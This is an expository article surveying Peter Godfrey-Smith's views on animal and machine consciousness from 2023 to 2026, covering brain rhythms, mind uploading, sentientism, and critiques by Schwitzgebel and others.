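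Godfrey-Smith concedes that none of this shows that biology matters. He thinks that the usual arguments for substrate neutrality are bad, but that the view could still contain a lot of truth, and that a computer of present-day design might reproduce everything that matters very much. His criticism only "frees us up to ask those questions again". He bases his positive case for biology on the rhythms and the fly experiments.

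### Which systems could be conscious

His verdicts follow from the two parts of his account: a point of view and the brain's combination of network activity with large-scale electrical patterns. An artificial system would need to physically have both, rather than just calculate a model of them.

| System | Point of view | Brain-like activity | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | No | No | Not on present hardware |
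| Robots with good senses | Closer | Depends on what controls them | Not with an ordinary computer in control |
| Brain organoids | No | To some extent | Unsettled, and may pose practical problems "quite soon" |
| Neural-artificial hybrids | Varies | Yes, with enough neural tissue | Unsettled, and may also pose problems soon |
| Insects | Yes | Yes, at least in flies | Probably sentient, though many may be in a gray area |
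| Plants and bacteria | Simple agency only | No nervous system | No |

Language models have improved greatly since Godfrey-Smith gave this talk in October 2023, but that doesn't weaken his claim about hardware, which applies whatever program a computer is running. His claim that language models lack a point of view is easier to challenge, because a model that acts through software tools and then receives the results has at least something like the loop between sensing and action that he describes in animals. He could reply that the model only simulates such a loop.

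Godfrey-Smith allowed that a machine with diffuse patterns of activity like the brain's might be conscious, and that it might not have to be alive or use the same materials as animals. Campero and colleagues therefore class his objection as a practical challenge, which makes digital consciousness improbable but doesn't rule it out. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that the possibility of AI consciousness depends mainly on whether having experiences requires biological states. Godfrey-Smith doesn't insist on that requirement, so by Saad's test his view leaves conscious AI possible.

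Brain organoids are clumps of nerve cells grown in a laboratory. Some spontaneously develop rhythms like those in our brains, though they have no senses and no body to control. In a lecture at Harvard that April, Godfrey-Smith had called them the flip side of robots. A robot might have something like a point of view without the brain's electrical activity, while an organoid has some of that activity but no point of view. He can't yet say which is closer to having experience, because he is unsure how these two parts of his account are related.

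### Moral caution without a sharp line

Godfrey-Smith thinks a fly and a computer program are uncertain cases for very different reasons, whereas on the familiar view the reason may be the same. A fly has a nervous system, rhythmic brain activity and a point of view, but its brain is so small and simple that it may not have enough of what matters. In his view, a present-day computer lacks the relevant kind of activity altogether. He therefore thinks there is more reason to be morally cautious about many animals distantly related to us than about present computers.

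This conclusion relies on sentientism, which he assumed in the New York talk but had examined in the Whitehead Lectures at Harvard on 13 and 14 April 2023. *Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023), the revised text of the second lecture, states it as "All and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration." A narrow version requires the capacity for pleasure or pain, and a broad version accepts any felt experience. He used to wonder whether insects met only the broad version, since they might see the world without feeling pain. The study of bumblebees and heated feeders made him take that possibility less seriously.

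He also discussed animals much simpler than bees. After an electric shock, snails and fly larvae, which have only tens of thousands of neurons, become more sensitive in general, not only to whatever hurt them. He calls this a mood-like state and sees in it the faintest version of the integrated response that supports the case for octopus pain.

The word "only" in the principle excludes organisms that pursue their own good without feeling anything. In a 2019 study, evening primrose flowers produced sweeter nectar within three minutes of exposure to the recorded sound of a flying bee. Godfrey-Smith counts this as a simple kind of agency, although he doubts that plants are sentient. The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum base their ethics of animals on agency but extend it only to sentient animals. Godfrey-Smith thinks this restriction doesn't follow from agency, because a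 plant's good is not a different kind of good from an animal's.

He still keeps the restriction. He thinks people discover the limits of sentience but decide on the boundaries of moral consideration, and that some decisions are more reasonable than others. He considers respect for autonomy a good way to organise human society but sees less reason to extend it to a primrose. He admits that this position is somewhat unsystematic, since it treats agency as mattering a great deal in people and not at all in beings that feel nothing.

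Gradualism poses a problem for sentientism. If weak gradualism were right, every being above the sharp line would count morally, and its degree of sentience would affect how it counted. On the strong version, which Godfrey-Smith favours, there is no clear point at which sentientism starts to apply. He ended the New York talk by asking what happens to moral consideration in that case, without giving an answer.

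He had a partial answer from the discussion at Harvard, where Selim Berker pointed out that worthiness also comes in degrees. Godfrey-Smith then proposed that beings that are "more clearly sentient" have interests more worthy of consideration. This wording conflates how sentient an animal is with how sure anyone can be about it. An earthworm might be only faintly sentient, or it might be quite sentient while the evidence is poor, and these cases would call for different kinds of caution. A sliding scale also doesn't show how much weight to give a faint degree of sentience, which matters a great deal if farmers start raising insects for protein in huge numbers. Godfrey-Smith expects "sentience" eventually to give way to a finer set of concepts, with different features calling for different sorts of consideration.

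### Schwitzgebel's criticism

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, published in June 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel criticizes biological views of consciousness and distinguishes two kinds. Some hold that consciousness requires a broad ability, observable from outside or describable in coarse terms, that computers can't achieve. Others hold that a computer might match everything a frog can do, in those coarse terms, and still feel nothing because it lacks some low-level process.

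Schwitzgebel suggests that Godfrey-Smith might be read as saying that computers lack an ability that consciousness requires, though he says there is often some ambiguity. Anyone who holds this view must identify the ability, show that consciousness requires it, and show that computers could not realistically achieve it. Schwitzgebel thinks this will be hard, because most of the leading scientific candidates, such as self-monitoring, look like things an ordinary computer could do. Computers can't yet match a frog in a complex environment, but he thinks they may be on their way.

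Godfrey-Smith could accept nearly all of this. In the New York talk he did not claim that computers would never match what animals can do. In a March essay in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) suggests that having a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to cognition but a big difference to feeling. That puts him much closer to the view that computers lack a low-level process, and Schwitzgebel has other objections to that view.

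One of these is that consciousness would no longer seem to have any important psychological function. Suppose two systems learn flexibly, use language, cooperate and make long-term plans. It would be strange if one were conscious and the other felt nothing, and Schwitzgebel thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims such a difference. Godfrey-Smith denies that systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in consciousness, but he thinks a brain and a computer do different things inside.

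Pelczar distinguishes Block's view, that biology contributes something beyond function, from Cao's, that biology performs functions that nothing else can. In the 2026 essay Godfrey-Smith is closer to Cao, so he doesn't have to treat the material as important for its own sake. He still has to show why these particular fine-grained differences matter to feeling. His evidence links the rhythms to attention, sleep and anaesthesia in many kinds of animal, but all of those animals have nervous systems, so the evidence can't show that something without a nervous system feels nothing. In his book *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about theories based on humans and other vertebrates, and adding flies and octopuses doesn't remove the problem.

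Pober and Schwitzgebel argue in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that the universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species made of substantially different materials, and that some of these different kinds are conscious. This hardly affects Godfrey-Smith's view, which does not require Earth's chemistry for consciousness. A sophisticated alien with nothing like the brain's large-scale patterns would be the difficult case for him.

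Pober and Schwitzgebel's stronger objection is that critics of substrate neutrality focus too narrowly on humanlike consciousness. This focus limits what Godfrey-Smith's reply to the replacement argument can show, because silicon might support some other kind of experience even if nobody could copy a human mind in it. He had allowed for this at Harvard in 2023, when he said that artificial systems look different once the question is about minimal cases rather than copies of human minds. He thought it reasonable to expect more brain-like machines to enter the gray area "before too long".

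## Mind uploading, artificial sentience and appearances from 2024 to 2026

Mind uploading is the proposal to continue a person's mind as software on a computer. Godfrey-Smith explained why he doubts it in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The episode, *Peter Godfrey-Smith on interfering with wild nature, accepting death*, was released on 3 October 2024. The discussion of computers arose from the topic of death and lasted about sixteen minutes.

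In the last chapter of *Living on Earth*, Godfrey-Smith considers whether we should accept dying. He likes life and doesn't want to die soon, but he thinks of living things as filling slots that others will fill after them, as the matter in each body passes on to other organisms. When Rodriguez suggested that uploading might remove the limit on slots, Godfrey-Smith said he didn't think it was feasible.

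Godfrey-Smith's objection to uploading is that he doubts an upload would feel anything. He doesn't rest it on the common worry about whether the copy would really be you. He told Rodriguez that he basically agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a person has less of a lasting core than people suppose. On Philosophy Talk's *What's So Special About Humans?*, which first aired in December 2024, he said he had no argument against someone who simply doesn't want their experiences to end. An upload that felt nothing would be no use to that person.

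### Simulating a rhythm and having one

Godfrey-Smith thinks experience depends partly on the brain's network of firing cells and partly on its large-scale electrical rhythms. He told Rodriguez that a computer can have a moderately good copy of the network, but that the rhythms are "a totally different matter". A program could track what the rhythms would be doing, but they would not physically occur in the machine.

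A program could calculate a rhythm of ten cycles a second by storing a voltage for each patch of a simulated brain and repeatedly updating the numbers. On a slow machine, one simulated second might take an hour. The output would show ten waves, though nothing in the machine had risen and fallen ten times in a second. A faster machine could change the numbers at the right speed, but it still wouldn't have charged particles moving back and forth together across billions of membranes.

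People who expect uploading to work assume that an ordinary computer running the right program would produce another instance of the brain's activity. Functionalists can defend this assumption. The numbers stored in a simulation are physical states of the chip. If the numbers representing a brain rhythm affect the simulated neurons, and the neurons affect those numbers in turn, then something in the chip has the same pattern of causes and effects as the rhythm has in a brain. For a functionalist that pattern is what matters, so a detailed enough simulation is itself an instance of the activity. Computers do much of their processing in sequence, but *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* points out that they are fast enough to approximate continuous and parallel processes well.

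Godfrey-Smith strengthens this reply by granting, in his 2026 essay on brain rhythms, that a computer can give cell-to-cell activity "a kind of physical reality". Simulated neurons in an ordinary computer don't act on each other directly. Like the simulated rhythm, they are numbers that a processor fetches and updates. If that is enough to make the network real, it is unclear why it isn't enough for the rhythm.

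He could answer that a network is only a pattern of which cells affect which, and that this pattern can be preserved in numbers, whereas a rhythm depends on the sizes and shapes of the parts that sustain it. Or he could say that the computer only simulates the network too. He told Rodriguez that he sees a real difference between simulation and physical presence in general, "and especially in the case of these brain oscillations". The rhythms would then no longer be essential to his case against uploading, because the general difference would be enough. A functionalist would say that he was assuming what is in dispute.

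The same issue bears on whether we might be living in a computer simulation. David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* that we should take the possibility seriously. Godfrey-Smith argued that we shouldn't in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), and continued the exchange in *Simulation Scenarios* (2024). If simulated brains feel nothing, then anyone who feels something can rule out being one, but could still be a real brain that receives simulated signals.

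### Two kinds of artificial neuron

Rodriguez asked what would happen if someone replaced every neuron in a brain with a silicon one. Godfrey-Smith said it depends on what the silicon parts do.

In the usual version, each part is a relay, which adds up incoming signals and either fires or doesn't. He said a brain made of relays would have no large-scale rhythms. He thinks the rhythms consist mostly of charged particles seeping across cell membranes, not of many cells firing at once, though he called this "quite a controversial point". Since the rhythms influence when cells fire, losing them would change what the brain does. This change would be much larger than the slight differences in timing he had discussed in New York.

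He also considered a replacement part that did everything a neuron does, including the seepage and its subtle electrical effects on neighbouring cells. He said people have discussed this case less, and that he doesn't know nearly enough to confidently rule out anyone ever building such a part. If a person's neurons were replaced with parts like this, his view would give him no clear reason to think that the person had stopped feeling anything.

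A case in between, which neither of them raised, would be harder for Godfrey-Smith. In this case, the relays would be connected to an outside computer that calculates what the rhythms would have been and adjusts each relay's firing to match. Every cell would fire almost exactly when it otherwise would have, and the person would talk and act as before, but no rhythm would span the brain. Godfrey-Smith could consistently say that the experience had gone, because the brain would be working differently. But he could no longer explain the importance of the rhythms by their effect on firing, since the computer would preserve that effect. He would also have to accept that someone could praise the smell of coffee without experiencing it, which the replacement argument was meant to make hard to believe.

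### How sure he is

His boldest statement to Rodriguez was "I guess I don't think there will ever be digital minds." He thinks a digital system would lack too many features of nervous systems. He allowed that wholly artificial minds made of different materials might one day exist if their hardware had both the network and the rhythms, but he expects them to be further away than people often suppose.

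Godfrey-Smith thought it very unlikely that people could build large numbers of these machines, power them with a big solar array, and replicate their own minds in them, but added that he shouldn't be confident about that. He was "fairly confident" that people who discuss uploading ignore a lot that happens in brains and is probably important to experience.

The modest claim doesn't establish the bold one, because if the neglected features only probably matter, digital minds might still be possible. Godfrey-Smith had acknowledged this in August 2024 on Writer's Voice, where he said of the link between rhythms and experience "that's where I put my bets" and added that everyone pronouncing on the question could be wrong. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* includes him among theorists who regard AI consciousness as "a far-distant prospect if it's possible at all". That is fair as long as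 "AI" includes machines with new kinds of hardware.

### Whether to build machines that feel

Godfrey-Smith also told Writer's Voice that at a conference about a year earlier, he had described the hardware a conscious machine would need and found himself calling this an invitation to design some. He woke up the next morning wondering if that was a good idea. If there is a barrier between intelligence and feeling, he said, maybe we shouldn't rush to break it down, because building simple sentient machines might be "quite a cruel practice".

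He gave Rodriguez the same reason. The first sentient machines would be under our control, and their experience would probably be "klutzy" and "messed-up". If he were a disembodied spirit, he would not want to come down to Earth and live as one of them. He applies the same kind of test to farming in *Living on Earth*. He would rather not be reincarnated at all than come back as a factory-farmed pig or chicken, but would quite happily come back as a cow on a humane farm. In *What It's Like to Be an Octopus* (Kozhevnikova and Godfrey-Smith, 2025), an interview for a Polish journal of animal studies, he says that every animal people control should have a life worth living. The same standard would presumably apply to machines that feel.

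As he said, this is an argument for caution about the early machines. It gives no reason to keep the barrier forever if later machines could have good lives. It also depends on the barrier existing. If ordinary computers can support feeling, people who trust the barrier could overlook suffering in machines that already exist. He admits he could be wrong about the rhythms, but he didn't discuss this risk in either interview.

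He discussed the matter again on Philosophy Talk, in an episode recorded before an audience at a bookshop in Menlo Park, California. A man from Fremont asked whether AI could develop consciousness. Godfrey-Smith replied that it would have to be AI in a different, more brain-like kind of machine. He said that, since they were in Silicon Valley, this could be taken as an invitation to the hardware engineers listening, then wondered aloud whether that was the right message.

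Another member of the audience asked about the prospects for neuroscience, and Godfrey-Smith was more optimistic than some of his colleagues. He expected that people would one day be able to read a description of the processes in a brain, even an octopus's or a bee's, and understand why being that animal feels the way it does. He guessed that this would take decades rather than centuries. Such an explanation might also settle whether machines can be conscious, because it would show which of the brain's processes a machine would need.

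### Lectures and interviews about animals

Most of his other appearances in these years were about animals and simpler organisms. On 6 and 7 November 2024 he gave the Kant Lectures at Stanford, titled "Mind Around Us". According to the abstract in Stanford University's *Kant Lecture Series with Dr. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Lecture 1* (2024), both the network organisation of nervous systems and their large-scale dynamic properties have roots in organisms without neurons. This complicates his claim that nervous systems are special, since he has to explain what they add to features that began without them. The second lecture, according to Stanford University's *Kant Lecture Series with Dr. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Lecture 2* (2024), was to discuss how the most minimal sentience relates to the most minimal cognition, and neither abstract mentions AI.

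For 2025, Godfrey-Smith lists the Royce Lectures at Brown University ("Life and Mind"), a Karl Popper lecture on tolerance and free expression, and the Basser Memorial Lecture at Monash University in Australia ("Evolution and Animal Minds"). University of California Television (UCTV) has a lecture with the same title as the Monash one, recorded on 24 September 2025, but doesn't say where he gave it. The description in UCTV's *Evolution and Animal Minds with Peter Godfrey-Smith* (2025), dated 6 December, covers gradualism and whether experience is a single feature with variations or a cluster of distinct traits, but doesn't mention machines.

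Machines didn't come up in the Polish interview either. Godfrey-Smith said there that he had been happy to sign the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024, and he approved of its cautious wording. Some people had wanted it to end with a stronger statement about how to treat sentient animals. He saw a problem with insects, because their interests often conflict with ours and we can't simply "make peace" with them. He suggested that chemists might one day develop insecticides with the insects' likely experiences in mind.

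He also appeared on Alex O'Connor's philosophy podcast, in an episode titled *The Strange World of Animal Consciousness*, whose page gives no date. O'Connor's timestamps run to nearly two hours and include panpsychism (the view that everything is conscious), how experiences combine into one consciousness, and shrimp farming. None of them refers to computers.

### Which part of biology matters

*Biological naturalism* is the view that the biological details of nervous systems might affect whether something has a mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of its best-known supporters, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In a short commentary, *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), Godfrey-Smith welcomes Seth's defence of the view but thinks Seth develops it in the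 wrong direction.

He criticises *predictive processing*, the theory that a brain constantly guesses what is going on around it and corrects its guesses when they don't match what it senses. He thinks this may well be how perception works in many animals. In its most ambitious form, though, the theory holds that everything an organism does serves to minimise the surprise of what it senses. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the animal's model, so less probable observations are more surprising.

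Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all his life in a den, ambushing prey. No female will come to him, so he has to leave and face many uncertainties if he wants to mate. Staying home another day always means less surprise, but a male who never goes out leaves no offspring. Seth had answered an earlier argument of this kind by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same.

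He adds the case of corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once. A coral never finds out whether it timed this well, so good timing can't make what it senses more predictable. He thinks "prediction" is only a metaphor if it refers to natural selection favouring genes for good timing, and it then no longer constrains what any individual does. Selection sometimes favours strategies whose results vary little, but a risky strategy can still win if its successes are large enough.

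A defender of the theory could say that evolution has given the male spider an expectation of mating, so an empty den becomes more and more surprising. This would save the principle, but almost any behaviour that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce could count as expected in the same way, so the principle would rule out very little.

The disagreement matters for machines because computers already predict well, and language models learn by predicting text. A biological naturalist who puts prediction at the centre therefore needs something else to distinguish brains from computers, and for Seth that is life. Godfrey-Smith told Writer's Voice that he resists, to some extent, the idea that being alive makes the big difference, because he thinks "nervous systems are where the action is". So he can allow that a machine with the right rhythms might feel something without being alive.

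### The 2026 essay

On 31 March 2026, the website IAI News published an essay by Godfrey-Smith as *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*. He posted the same essay on his own site as *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*. In their introduction, the IAI editors suggest that perhaps only living brains can be conscious. Godfrey-Smith does not go that far in the essay. He says that a future artificial system might have the rhythms needed for consciousness without being fully alive.

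Godfrey-Smith calls systems such as ChatGPT "disturbingly impressive" candidates for artificial minds. He says the whole discussion was hypothetical in the last century because there were no convincing candidates. He leaves open whether such systems are genuinely intelligent and mostly explores the possibility that a computer could be intelligent without feeling anything. He doesn't discuss AI agents.

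Most of the essay is about whether the rhythms do anything. Many neuroscientists think they don't, and he compares the rhythms, on this view, to the hum of an old computer. Synchrony alone is little evidence that they do, since pendulum clocks synchronise too. The rhythms might instead keep brain activity under control without contributing to thoughts or feelings. The fly experiments couldn't rule out either view.

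He now also cites research in which experimenters directly changed a rhythm in people's brains. People did better at memory tasks when an electrical device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised. This is evidence that at least one rhythm has an effect. It is weaker evidence against the idea that rhythms only keep the brain running smoothly, because a smoother-running brain might also remember better. Better memory also doesn't show that what people felt had changed.

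Godfrey-Smith also says that a feeling machine might need hardware in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affect how its rhythms are maintained, and in which the nodes of the network have something resembling cell membranes. He knew of no existing hardware like this. He adds that the goal-directedness of individual cells in brains might also matter, and might be hard to bring into a computer. If it does matter, the right rhythms might not be enough for a machine to feel.

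None of this reverses what he said in 2023, though he may have become more cautious about timing. At Harvard that year he said more brain-like machines might enter the gray area "before too long", while in 2024 he told Rodriguez that artificial sentience was further in the future than people had supposed. Both could be true, since a machine could be a borderline case long before anyone built one that clearly felt something, and he gave no dates for either.
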